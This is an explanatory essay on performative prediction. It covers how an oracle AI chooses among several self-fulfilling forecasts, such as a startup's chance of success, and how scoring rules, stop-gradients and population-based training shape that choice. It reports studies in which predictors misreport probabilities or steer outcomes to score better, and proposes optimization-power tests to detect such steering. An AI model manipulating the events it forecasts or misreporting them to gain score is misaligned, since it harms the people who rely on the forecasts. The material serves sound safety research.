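# Choosing Among Self-Consistent Forecasts: When Selection Amounts to Having a Goal

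## Forecasts that make themselves true, and the claim that choosing one is steering

A performative prediction is a prediction that influences the event it describes. Forecasting rain doesn't change the weather, but people may act on a forecast about people. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A prediction can also make itself false, as when a traffic service predicts a clear road and drivers switch to it and fill it up.

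Sometimes several forecasts of the same event would each come true if announced. The forecaster then has to choose one, and the choice helps determine what happens. Some AI safety researchers infer that a machine built only to predict would be steering the world when it made such a choice. The oldest of the definitions needed to test this inference come from economics.

### Correct public predictions

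In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible. Any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what businesses and consumers did, and so would become inaccurate.

The economists Grunberg and Modigliani gave a formal reply in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). They separated private predictions, which forecasters keep to themselves and which therefore change nothing, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can still come true. They studied market prices, while Herbert Simon, writing in the same year, studied election forecasts, where a published poll may draw voters towards the likely winner or the underdog.

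Both arguments depend on a reaction function. When the forecast is a probability, this function g maps the announced probability p to g(p), the probability of the event once people have heard the announcement. A forecast is self-consistent if g(p) = p, meaning that it is still correct after publication. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of g.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's proof as a drawing exercise. A square has the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, and the two are equal on its diagonal. A mark on the left edge shows the result of announcing 0, and a mark on the right edge shows the result of announcing 1. Any unbroken curve that joins the marks inside the square must touch the diagonal. In symbols, g(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, so if g is continuous, the difference must be zero somewhere.

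If people's response to a forecast is not continuous, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a town ignores any forecast that puts the chance of an epidemic below 0.5, which makes the actual chance 0.8, and stays at home after any forecast of 0.5 or more, which makes it 0.2. No single number is then correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may also fail to exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data.

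A forecaster also has to find the self-consistent forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in the 1954 model must know the whole reaction function, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, has since removed much of this difficulty. A learning system can efficiently find calibrated public predictions by publishing forecasts and observing what follows, without knowing g in advance or assuming continuity, if it can randomize. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives probability v happen a fraction v of the time. But Perdomo warns that a predictor can pass every calibration test of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, while a different predictor would have been far more accurate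 because it would have brought about different outcomes.

All this concerns whether a correct forecast exists and how to find one. Which forecast to announce when there are several is a separate question. Grunberg returned to the subject three decades later in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) and still claimed only that in most cases "at least one correct prediction exists".

Whether there is more than one self-consistent forecast depends on how strongly people react to the announcement. If every change in the announcement moves the event's probability by less than the change itself, there is exactly one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) restates this standard result for forecasts that affect the outcome. For there to be two or more, the event's probability must move at least as much as the announcement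 over some range, which can happen when people copy one another. Palacio-Vera's model contains "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run, and "hermits", who do the opposite, as drivers do when they avoid an expected jam. A population of hermits gives a falling reaction function, which can cross the diagonal only once, while trackers give a rising one, which may cross it repeatedly. Oesterheld and colleagues use a bank run as their example, with self-consistent forecasts at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

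### The founder's startup

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, works through a similar case. A founder asks an oracle, that is, an AI system that only answers questions, how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too. A confident answer brings in money and effort and a bleak one drives them away. Heitzig's reaction function is

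g(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(−25p/12 − 25/36).

The added product is zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so these are the self-consistent forecasts. Its last factor keeps g rising throughout and within the permitted range, with g(0) = 0.05 and g(1) = 0.95, so the startup has a 5% chance of success even when the forecast is certain failure. Heitzig built the formula to have these crossings, not to estimate how investors behave. A real founder's prospects would presumably change much less in response to one published forecast, but the argument only requires more than one crossing.

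The slope of g at each crossing determines whether a small error shrinks or grows. At 0.1 the slope is about 0.49, so each correction roughly halves the error. If the oracle announces 0.11, the true chance becomes about 0.105, and announcing 0.105 halves the error again. At 0.9 the slope is about 0.79, so errors also shrink, but more slowly. At 0.8 the slope is about 1.17, so errors grow. If the oracle announces 0.81, the true chance becomes about 0.812, and if it keeps correcting itself, its forecast drifts up to 0.9. If it starts at 0.79, its forecast drifts down to 0.1. The forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 are therefore stable, while 0.8 is unstable, even though it is correct if the oracle announces it exactly.

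The basin of a self-consistent forecast is the set of starting forecasts that lead to it under repeated updating. Every starting forecast below 0.8 leads to 0.1, and every one above 0.8 leads to 0.9. The basin of 0.8 contains only 0.8 itself.

One starting point has a special status. The baseline forecast is the probability of the event if the oracle announces nothing informative, and Heitzig sets it at 0.4. It is not self-consistent. If the oracle published 0.4, the founder's chance would fall to 0.31; if it corrected itself to 0.31, the chance would fall to 0.23, then to 0.17, and so on down to 0.1. (Heitzig's paper lists 0.40, 0.31, 0.27. The 0.27 belongs to his version in which the oracle may report several values at once.)

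| Announced forecast | Resulting chance of success | Expected squared error | Where repeated updating ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 (baseline) | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The column of squared errors is relevant to one obvious way of choosing which forecast the oracle announces, which is to grade it for accuracy. Forecasts are usually graded with a proper scoring rule. Let S(p, q) be the expected score for reporting p when the event's probability is q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, meaning that no report has a higher expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Squared error, with low values counting as good, is strictly proper because a report of p has expected error q(1 − p)²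 + (1 − q)p², which is smallest only at p = q, where it equals q(1 − q).

The guarantee assumes that q stays fixed whatever the forecaster reports. In the founder's case q is g(p), so it changes with the report. Announcing 0 then has an expected error of 0.05, lower than that of any self-consistent forecast, although 0 is false. More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, some reaction functions have only one self-consistent forecast, and it is not the best-scoring report. They also show that, under fairly mild assumptions, a best-scoring report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never self-consistent.

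Suppose the designers forbid such reports and allow only self-consistent ones. Scoring by squared error then rules out 0.8 but ties 0.1 with 0.9, even though the startup will very likely fail if the forecast is 0.1 and very likely succeed if it is 0.9. The choice between those two forecasts has to depend on something other than accuracy.

### The claim

The claim that whatever breaks the tie between self-fulfilling forecasts amounts to steering grew out of research on "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as a safer alternative to AI agents. They acknowledge that when several predictions would each be correct once made, a system built only to predict could conceivably be free, in effect, to choose any of them. They also worry about questions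 with impossible premises, for which the conditional probability is undefined and any answer satisfies the training objective. They write that such leeway would give the system "degrees of freedom" to influence the world, which a hidden agentic process inside it could exploit.

One of their remedies is to ask a counterfactual question about how likely the event would be if the answer had no effect. For the founder, the answer would be about 0.4. Heitzig objects that the answer does have an effect once she reads it, so 0.4 no longer applies to her situation. He prefers to ask what will happen after she has read the answer, and to acknowledge that several answers are self-consistent.

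Heitzig writes of the several self-consistent values that "choosing among them is an act", and of the oracle that "whichever rule it uses to pick is a lever it could learn to pull". The founder asked for a number that would still be true after she had heard it. Three numbers meet that condition, so something other than her question must decide between them. A capable system could in principle use that discretion to favour some outcomes, perhaps worlds that are easier to predict. Heitzig does not object to the influence itself, since people consult an oracle because they want to be influenced by what they learn. He proposes removing the choice by having the oracle report a set of values under a rule fixed in advance.

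Oesterheld and colleagues do not necessarily treat selection as a fault. They would prefer an oracle that ignored its own influence, but failing that, they want it to choose good self-consistent forecasts over bad ones. On their view, an oracle that gave the founder a forecast of 0.9 because success is better than failure might be working as intended.

### Three questions inside the claim

"Steering" can mean several things, and the sense Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give it doesn't require a goal. They divide a forecaster's possible gains into two parts. Learning fits the forecast to the world as it is, and steering changes the world so that the forecast scores better. Suppose the oracle has been announcing a 0.8 chance of success, with an expected squared error of 0.16, and switches to 0.9. Against the old chance of success, the new forecast is slightly worse, with an error of 0.17. Once the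 investors have reacted, the chance is 0.9 and the error is 0.09. The whole improvement came from steering, and that would be true even if the oracle had switched because of a typing error.

So the first question is whether the choice of forecast affects the world. For the founder it does, by 80 percentage points between the lowest self-consistent forecast and the highest, but that follows from g alone. A clerk who picked one of the three forecasts at random would affect her prospects as much as an oracle that had a goal for her company.

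Whether the pick is optimized for something is a separate question, because optimization requires an ordering of the possible results and a process that favours those ranked higher. Drawing from the clerk's hat involves no such process. Training that kept whatever lowered squared error would supply one, and so would a programmer who wanted startups to flourish and wrote the program to print the largest self-consistent number whenever a founder asked. The programmer would have finished optimizing before the program ran.

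It is harder to say whether the system itself has a goal. The programmer had one, and her program serves it, but the program would still print the largest number if a founder asked how likely she was to go bankrupt. Most people would require more than this before saying the program wants startups to succeed, and formal definitions of a goal disagree about how much more. A system with a goal may also have no choice to make. If it must give a self-consistent forecast and only one exists, a system that strongly prefers the founder's success will announce the same number as a system with no preferences.

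Heitzig's phrases concern different ones of these questions. Calling the choice "an act" is persuasive if it means that the founder's world depends on the choice. Calling the rule "a lever" is a claim about what optimization could do with the choice, and he writes that the system *could learn* to pull it. When he refers to outcomes the system "happens to like", he assumes it already has a goal. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious about assuming a goal. They describe the freedom to choose as an opening that a hidden agent might use, but that can exist without such an agent.

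## How a forecasting system comes to pick one self-consistent forecast

An oracle that must answer the founder with a single number follows some selection rule, which may be a line of code or a side effect of training. Different rules can lead to opposite outcomes for her company, so we have to find out which rule a system follows before we can judge whether it steers.

### Five selection rules

Under the highest-number rule, the oracle announces the self-consistent forecast with the largest value, however the question is worded. For the founder, that is 0.9. Under the preferred-outcome rule, it announces the self-consistent forecast that makes a particular event most likely. If that event is her success, the forecast is again 0.9, so the answer to this one question doesn't show which rule the oracle follows.

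The two rules can produce different forecasts when the question is about failure. Suppose the startup's investors treat a 90% forecast of failure the same as a 10% forecast of success. The self-consistent forecasts of failure are then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The highest-number rule still produces 0.9, and the startup probably fails, whereas the preferred-outcome rule now produces 0.1, and the startup probably succeeds.

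Designers can have good reasons for a preferred-outcome rule. Heitzig reports that the latest Scientist AI design lets its developers break ties in favour of the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm. The preferred outcome under this rule is the absence of harm.

The lowest-uncertainty rule picks the self-consistent forecast nearest to 0 or 1. Here it excludes 0.8 but leaves a tie between 0.1 and 0.9, which are equally near.

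The baseline rule starts from the baseline forecast of 0.4, updates it repeatedly and announces the value where it settles, 0.1. This value can differ from the stable forecast nearest to the baseline. With a baseline of 0.6, the nearest stable forecast would be 0.9, but updating would still lead down to 0.1 because 0.6 is below the threshold of 0.8. Heitzig considers a nearest-forecast version of his own proposal and rejects it, partly because its answer would flip at the midpoint between the two stable forecasts, which has no significance for how people react.

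Finally, the random rule picks one of the self-consistent forecasts at random. If each is equally likely to be picked, the founder's chance of success averages 0.6 over many picks.

| Selection rule | Forecast if she asks about success | Forecast if she asks about failure | Resulting chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-number | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the question |
| Lowest-uncertainty | 0.1 or 0.9 (tie) | 0.1 or 0.9 (tie) | 0.1 or 0.9 |
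| Baseline | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Preferred-outcome (success) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Random | 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2 or 0.9 | 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 |

Real systems may combine these rules, for instance by using the lowest-uncertainty rule and breaking ties at random. Training may also break a tie in favour of the forecast that a simpler model can produce.

### What accuracy decides

If the oracle may only give self-consistent forecasts, grading it for accuracy leads to the lowest-uncertainty rule. The expected squared error of a self-consistent forecast p is p(1 − p), which shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. A forecast of 0.8 therefore has a higher expected error (0.16) than forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9, which tie at 0.09.

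The tie depends on where Heitzig happened to put the crossings. If the upper one were at 0.91, its expected error would be about 0.082, and an oracle graded this way would announce probable success. If the lower one were at 0.09 instead, the oracle would announce probable failure. Neither change has anything to do with whether success is good.

Other scoring rules can break the tie, but no strictly proper rule can make 0.8 the best-scoring forecast. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, the expected score of a self-consistent forecast is a convex function of p, meaning its graph curves upwards. Such a function is highest at one end of any set of candidates, so for a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring self-consistent forecast is always the lowest or the highest one available.

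### When the forecast need not be self-consistent

An oracle that simply maximizes its score has no reason to stay with self-consistent forecasts. If q = g(p) is the event's probability after the announcement, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is the penalty for announcing something false. The second is the uncertainty that remains about the event, which the oracle can reduce by pushing q towards 0 or 1.

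Suppose the oracle announces 0.91 instead of 0.9. The founder's chance rises to about 0.908, so the forecast is slightly wrong and incurs a penalty of about five millionths. But the remaining uncertainty falls from 0.09 to about 0.084, which outweighs the penalty and improves the oracle's expected score. A reader's comment under *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the same problem, describes these two pressures, toward accuracy and toward certainty, and suggests that they might explain human overconfidence, since confidence often helps people succeed.

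The error keeps falling as the forecast moves all the way to 0 or 1. At either end, the mismatch between the forecast and the actual probability adds 0.0025 to the error and the remaining uncertainty adds 0.0475, for the total of 0.05 found earlier. Between the ends, the error rises to about 0.25 for forecasts near 0.56 and then falls again, so no forecast does better than 0 or 1. A system that only maximized its score would therefore announce a forecast that is not self-consistent, and it would still have to choose between two forecasts with equal scores, one leading to near-certain failure and the other to near-certain success.

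Changing the scoring rule can also break this tie. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and its negative is the loss that developers use to train large language models. The loss for a confident error has no upper limit, so the oracle would avoid reporting 0 or 1. For the founder's reaction function, the best report is about 0.975, which makes the chance of success about 0.944 and has an expected loss of 0.232. The best low report is about 0.02, with an expected loss of 0.255. The oracle would therefore choose the high report under the logarithmic score, whereas it is indifferent under squared error. An engineer choosing between these two standard measures of accuracy would be unlikely to expect the choice to affect whether a company succeeds.

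The consequences can also be bad for everyone concerned. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without this care and a 20% chance with it. No forecast can be correct, because a forecast of 0.9 triggers the care and a forecast of 0.2 does not. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 0.7, the highest number that leaves these patients untreated. Its expected squared error is 0.2² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.13, whereas a forecast just above 0.7 would save most of the patients but have an expected error of about 0.41. A predictor can report 0.7 simply because it scores best, without any preference about whether patients live.

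### How far the best-scoring forecast strays

The founder's reaction function has an unusual shape. Oesterheld and colleagues study, in a more general setting, whether the problem disappears when forecasts have less influence. In their setting, an expert, human or machine, reports probabilities for a list of possible outcomes and maximizes its expected score. The expert knows how each report would affect the outcome, but the person asking does not.

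The proof that the only self-consistent forecast can have a lower expected score than a false one starts with a public so suggestible that every forecast comes true exactly. All forecasts are then self-consistent, and any strictly proper scoring rule gives some of them a higher expected score than others. The public's reaction can then be weakened very slightly, so that one of the lower-scoring forecasts is the only self-consistent one left. A higher-scoring forecast is now slightly false, but if the change is small enough, its expected score is still higher.

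They also derive limits on the error. For squared error and a yes-or-no event, the gap between the best-scoring report and the event's real probability is at most half the steepest slope of the reaction function. Suppose each percentage point added to the forecast raises the event's probability by a fifth of a point, and the only self-consistent forecast is 0.8. The gap can then be at most 10 points. The best-scoring report is 0.9, while the real probability is 0.82, so a fairly weak influence produces an error of 8 points. The incentive to give that report is small, however, because its expected squared error is 0.154, against 0.16 for the self-consistent one. A noisy training process might not pick up the difference.

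In their simulations of yes-or-no events with straight-line reaction functions, errors reached this limit for slopes up to 0.5. They then simulated events with five possible outcomes, using 1,000 randomly generated reaction functions, but abandoned 52 of these because the computation took too long. They measured the error as the straight-line distance between the reported probabilities and the real ones. It averaged 0.10 and exceeded about 0.14 in a quarter of cases. On average, the reports were 0.15 away from the self-consistent forecast.

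These figures describe invented audiences, since nobody measured how real people respond. The simulations also use straight-line reaction functions, which almost always have just one self-consistent forecast. They therefore show how much a score-maximizer would misreport, but not which self-consistent forecast it would pick if there were several.

Can a better scoring rule remove the incentive? For yes-or-no events it nearly can. Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecast p that is correct. At a best-scoring report strictly between 0 and 1, the gain from moving the world must balance the loss from misreporting, which gives

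p − g(p) = g′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p).

Here g′ is the slope of the reaction function, G′ is the slope of G, and G″ is the rate at which that slope changes. A designer who knows a limit on g′ can make the error as small as desired by choosing a steep exponential for G, which keeps G′/G″ small everywhere.

The drawback is a very uneven incentive to be accurate. If the reaction function's slope is at most 1 and the designer wants an error of no more than 0.01, Oesterheld and colleagues' formula penalizes a given small error about 130,000 times as heavily near a probability of 2/3 as near 1/2. A system trained this way might hardly learn to forecast probabilities near 1/2. They prove that every scoring rule with the same guarantee has a similar problem, and that for three or more outcomes no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

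Even where the exponential rule works, it chooses between self-consistent forecasts. Its curve always rises, so the self-consistent forecast that gives the highest probability to the outcome the designer listed first scores best. If the designer lists the outcome named in the question first, the oracle follows something very close to the highest-number rule. If the designer lists success first for every question, the oracle follows something close to the preferred-outcome rule. A designer who uses the exponential rule only to get honest forecasts therefore also gives the oracle a preference between futures.

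### Training that ignores the forecast's effect

So far the oracle has known how its forecast would change the world and has taken credit for the change. Many training methods do not give it that credit. In gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, a program repeatedly nudges the system in whichever direction reduces its error. For squared error, the slope of the expected error with respect to the forecast is

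2(p − q) + (1 − 2p)g′(p).

The first term compares the forecast with the world as it is, and the second measures how much the error changes because the forecast affects the world. A programmer can remove the second term with a stop-gradient, an operation that makes the software treat q as a constant.

A stop-gradient leaves only the first term, which is zero exactly when p = q, so training can stop only at a self-consistent forecast. At 0.9, the first term is zero and the second is about −0.63, so training with a stop-gradient would leave the forecast there, while training with both terms would push it towards 1.

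Suppose the oracle forecasts a 0.7 chance that the startup will succeed at the start of training, which makes the true chance about 0.674. Training with the stop-gradient lowers the forecast towards the true chance, which also falls, until both reach 0.1. Training with both terms raises the forecast to 1, because the benefit of a more predictable outcome outweighs the forecast's growing inaccuracy. The startup ends up with a 10% chance of success under the first method and a 95% chance under the second, even though both methods start from the same forecast and use the same measure of error.

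Ordinary training on recorded outcomes usually omits the second term automatically. The system makes a forecast, the event happens or does not, and the calculation treats the result as fixed.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that several other procedures lead to self-consistent or nearly self-consistent forecasts. In one, the forecaster repeatedly replaces its forecast with the best response to the probability that its last forecast produced. In the founder example, this is the repeated updating described earlier, so an oracle that starts from 0.4 follows the baseline rule. Prediction markets, where traders bet on events, behave similarly if each trader is small, because no single trader gains much by moving the price and thereby the outcome.

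None of these procedures ranks the self-consistent forecasts. According to *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, which one results depends on where training starts and on the details of the procedure. The post describes this as a safety advantage, because the system does not optimize the choice for any goal. If the oracle's first forecast were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, about 80% of training runs would end at 0.1 and 20% at 0.9. This resembles the random rule, except that the odds depend on the sizes of the basins and training never ends at the unstable forecast of 0.8.

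Some developers will not want to leave the influence out. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes its field as a search for algorithms whose models perform well on the data those models bring about. For a company that only wants low error, a forecast that makes customers more predictable is an improvement. Developers who do want to leave the influence out can go further than a stop-gradient and train a predictor so that the consequences of its forecasts never affect the training signal.

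### How the influence can return

Even when nobody runs a gradient through a forecast's effect on the world, a system may come to exploit that effect. Hudson lists four routes:

- The model searches. It compares possible forecasts by their expected scores before announcing one, either because its designers built it that way or because it learned to, and so does for itself the comparing that feedback would otherwise do during training.
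- Something other than gradient descent selects among models. Developers may copy the best performers, or customers may abandon the forecaster with the worse record.
- A model trained only on historical data generalizes to a setting where its forecasts matter. In old records, a policy of reporting the truth and a policy of reporting whatever scores best give the same answers, because nothing the model reports can alter the past. They come apart once people start reading its forecasts.
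- Developers produce powerful models by some process that does not use gradient-based updates, in which case there is no gradient to block.

The best experimental evidence concerns selection among models. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests in which a learner could improve its results either by doing the intended task or by changing the conditions it would later face. In the forecasting test, a learner repeatedly guessed two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the most accurate guess was zero for both. But a guess above 0.5 for one removed all the randomness from the other at the next step. This immediately added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error, but made the next guess easier.

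Learners trained by gradient descent alone guessed close to zero. The experimenters then kept the same measure of error but added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations, learners often gave up present accuracy to make later guesses easier.

The other test was a game in which each player played against its own previous move. A player that defected gained half a point in the current round but lost a full point in the next. The experimenters set the learners to count only the current round, so they were meant to defect every time. Learners without population-based training did so, but those with it often cooperated, especially when the populations were large and the copying was frequent.

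Cooperation also appeared when copying took place after every round, so judging learners after several rounds does not seem to be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a correlation also contributed. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so cooperators tend to have good scores when learners are compared.

To check this, they tried Q-learning without any copying. This standard method estimates the value of each move from experience. The learner mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but the experimenters had given it an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and placed it in a favourable first round. Without these aids, it always learned to defect.

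Krueger and colleagues' third experiment simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in that type, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and changed readers' interests faster and further. At the same level of accuracy, it changed interests more than ordinary training did when accuracy was above 60%, and less when accuracy was below that. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can make use of the incentive. The simulated readers' interests would have changed under any recommender, so the experiment shows that selection can strengthen such an effect, but not how large the effect would be in a real news service.

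In the simple tests, the experimenters rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that another learner inherited the benefit of each manipulation. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and copying after every round, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy did not work in the news simulation.

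None of these learners had to choose between several self-consistent forecasts of one event, but the effect of copying should carry over to that case. If many oracles each advised a different founder and were trained with a stop-gradient, each would settle at 0.1 or 0.9. Both forecasts have an expected error of 0.09, so copying the more accurate oracles would favour neither, apart from luck. If the upper crossing were instead at 0.95, with an expected error of 0.0475, the optimistic oracles would score better and their copies would take over. The population would come to follow the lowest-uncertainty rule, even though no gradient step had rewarded an oracle for changing a founder's prospects.

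Hudson's experiments are more recent but address a narrower question. A small network predicted which of eight outcomes would follow each of eight actions, and a simulated decision-maker tended to choose the action that looked best. Hudson deliberately included the effect of the predictions on that choice in the training gradient. The network became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, because its predictions shifted the choice towards actions with predictable outcomes. After an initial improvement, its accuracy across all eight actions dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving.

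When Hudson instead scored two predictors against each other, so that one's gain was the other's loss, the manipulation did not develop. An outcome that is easier to predict raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains an advantage. Hudson also tried to remove the manipulation from networks that had already learned it. Blocking the gradient worked, but more slowly and less completely than competition between two predictors that made slightly different forecasts. Blocking the gradient late in training may leave some of the earlier behaviour in place.

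Because Hudson built the incentive into the gradient, these results do not show whether ordinary training would produce the same behaviour. No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 tests whether a trained language model exploits its influence on the events it forecasts, or which forecast it announces when any of several would come true if announced. For now, such a model's selection rule can only be inferred from how its developers trained it.

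## Measuring how far the pick narrows what happens

People can learn something from an oracle's picks even when nobody knows its selection rule. If it keeps announcing forecasts that lead to the same kind of result, something is probably favouring that result. Optimization power is an attempt to measure how strong that tendency is.

The definition comes from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), an essay by one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI. To apply it, rank the possible outcomes from best to worst, find the share of them that are at least as good as the outcome reached, and take the negative base-2 logarithm of that share:

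OP(x) = −log₂ μ(outcomes at least as good as x).

Here μ is a baseline measure, which gives each set of outcomes its share of the whole. If there are eight equally weighted outcomes and a process reaches the second best, the outcomes at least as good as that one have a share of 2/8, so the score is 2 bits. Each additional bit halves the share. The worst outcome always scores 0, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

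The formula needs two inputs, an ordering of the outcomes and a baseline measure. An observer who knows only that the oracle announced 0.9 has neither.

### Choosing a baseline

Suppose we have settled that success is better than failure, so 0.9 ranks first among the founder's three self-consistent forecasts. The score for announcing 0.9 still depends on what would have happened without any optimization.

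| Baseline | Share for 0.9 | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| The three self-consistent forecasts are equally likely | 1/3 | 1.58 bits |
| Only the two stable forecasts count, and they are equally likely | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| A starting forecast falls anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal chance, then settles | 1/5 | 2.32 bits |

The last row has the highest score because the basin of 0.9 covers only a fifth of the range. A fourth option is the baseline rule, which always leads to 0.1, so 0.9 has a share of zero and an infinite score.

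Each of these baselines is a reasonable description of an oracle with no preferences. The first is the random rule, and the third is roughly what training with a stop-gradient produces from a random start. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes the choice explicit by requiring a default distribution, which is the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. A reader argues in a comment on the post that finding the right default is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, and a baseline that captures this difference already contains most of the information the measure was supposed to provide.

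Another reader points out that someone who knew the oracle's code could predict every pick with certainty. If the baseline included that knowledge, every score would be 0, and an observer who knew everything would count nothing as an optimizer. The reply in the same thread is that the baseline should describe a world without an optimizer, so it shouldn't include knowledge of how the optimizer works. This answers the objection but leaves open which of the oracle's workings to remove to get that world.

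### Twenty founders

A single pick is weak evidence under any baseline, so suppose that 20 founders consult the oracle separately. Each has Heitzig's reaction function, and no founder's prospects affect another's. If the two stable forecasts are equally likely without optimization, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely patterns of picks. We can rank these patterns by how often the oracle picks success, meaning that it gives a founder the forecast of 0.9.

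If the oracle picks success for all 20, no other pattern is as good, and the score is 20 bits. If it picks success for 15, 21,700 patterns (about 2.1% of the total) have at least 15 successes, and the score is 5.6 bits. A random picker would do this well about once in 48 attempts.

The 20 picks have to be scored together. If they were scored separately, with 1 bit for each pick of success and 0 for each pick of failure, the oracle with 15 successes would score 15 bits, but a random picker would average 10 bits without optimizing anything.

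The score also depends on whether the outcomes are the forecasts or what happens to the companies. An oracle that announces 0.9 to all 20 founders can expect about 18 of their startups to succeed. If exactly 18 do, and the baseline gives each startup an even chance, the score is 12.3 bits instead of 20. The difference comes from luck that the oracle doesn't control.

### Paying for the ordering

All these scores assume that the oracle favours success, which the definition doesn't require. If the oracle announces 0.1, it has picked the outcome that a rival who wants the startup to fail would rank first, and if it announces 0.8, some other ordering ranks 0.8 first. Because any single pick is best under some ordering, one pick can't show whether the oracle was optimizing.

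More picks don't solve this by themselves. Suppose the oracle picks success for founders 1, 4, 5, 9 and so on, in no recognizable order. This pattern may score close to 0 bits if outcomes are ranked by the number of successes, but it scores the full 20 bits if they are ranked by closeness to the pattern itself. Yudkowsky raises the same difficulty with 30 coin flips that produce a random-looking string, and asks how anyone could know that no mind wanted that string.

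He answers by comparing message lengths. If a system is an optimizer, stating its goal and how powerful it is should shorten the description of what it does by more than the length of that statement. He calls the difference an "epistemic profit". This idea leads to a simple correction for the 20 founders.

Without any theory about the oracle, describing its picks takes 20 bits, one per founder. Now suppose the sender first states an ordering R, at a cost of L(R) bits. If the picks achieve b bits of optimization power under R, they belong to a set that contains a share 2⁻ᵇ of all the patterns. Saying which member of that set occurred takes only 20 − b bits. The whole message is L(R) + 20 − b bits long, so the saving is

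20 − (L(R) + 20 − b) = b − L(R),

that is, the bits achieved minus the bits needed to state the ordering.

To see the size of the correction, suppose an investigator writes down eight simple orderings before looking at the picks, such as "more successes are better" and "more failures are better". It takes one bit to specify whether an ordering is on this list and three more to specify which one it is. An ordering that isn't on the list must be spelled out as a target pattern, which takes 20 bits in addition to the first bit.

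| Picks for 20 founders | Ordering | Bits achieved | Cost of the ordering | Net bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success for all 20 | More successes are better | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Success for 15 | More successes are better | 5.6 | 4 | 1.6 |
| An arbitrary pattern | Closer to that pattern is better | 20 | 21 | −1 |

The net score gives an upper bound on the probability that a random picker would do as well. Under the baseline, the probability of scoring at least L(R) + m bits under a given ordering R is at most 2 to the power −(L(R) + m). If no ordering's code is the beginning of another's, the values of 2 to the power −L(R) sum to at most 1 across all orderings. So the probability that a random picker reaches m net bits under *any* of them is at most 2⁻ᵐ. For 20 successes, that limit is 1 in 65,536. For 15 successes it is about one in three, compared with 1 in 48 before accounting for the other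 orderings that could have been tried.

The theory that the oracle favours success does even worse on 15 picks out of 20 when judged by how much it shortens the message. The receiver must also be told how far up the ordering the result came, which can take another 4.4 bits because there are 21 possible numbers of successes. That is more than the 1.6 bits saved. If the oracle picked success every time, the theory would still save about 11.6 bits.

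The correction becomes more decisive as picks accumulate. With 200 founders, a perfect record of success scores 200 bits, and its ordering still takes only 4 bits to describe. An arbitrary pattern also scores 200 bits under an ordering made to fit it, but that ordering now takes 201 bits to describe.

### The choice of language

The number of bits needed to state an ordering depends on the language used. "More successes are better" is short in English but could be very long in another code. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reviews the standard theory behind this. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. It is uncomputable, and changing the programming language can shift it by a constant. That constant matters little for 200 picks but can change the conclusion for 20, so an investigator should choose the list of orderings before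 seeing the results.

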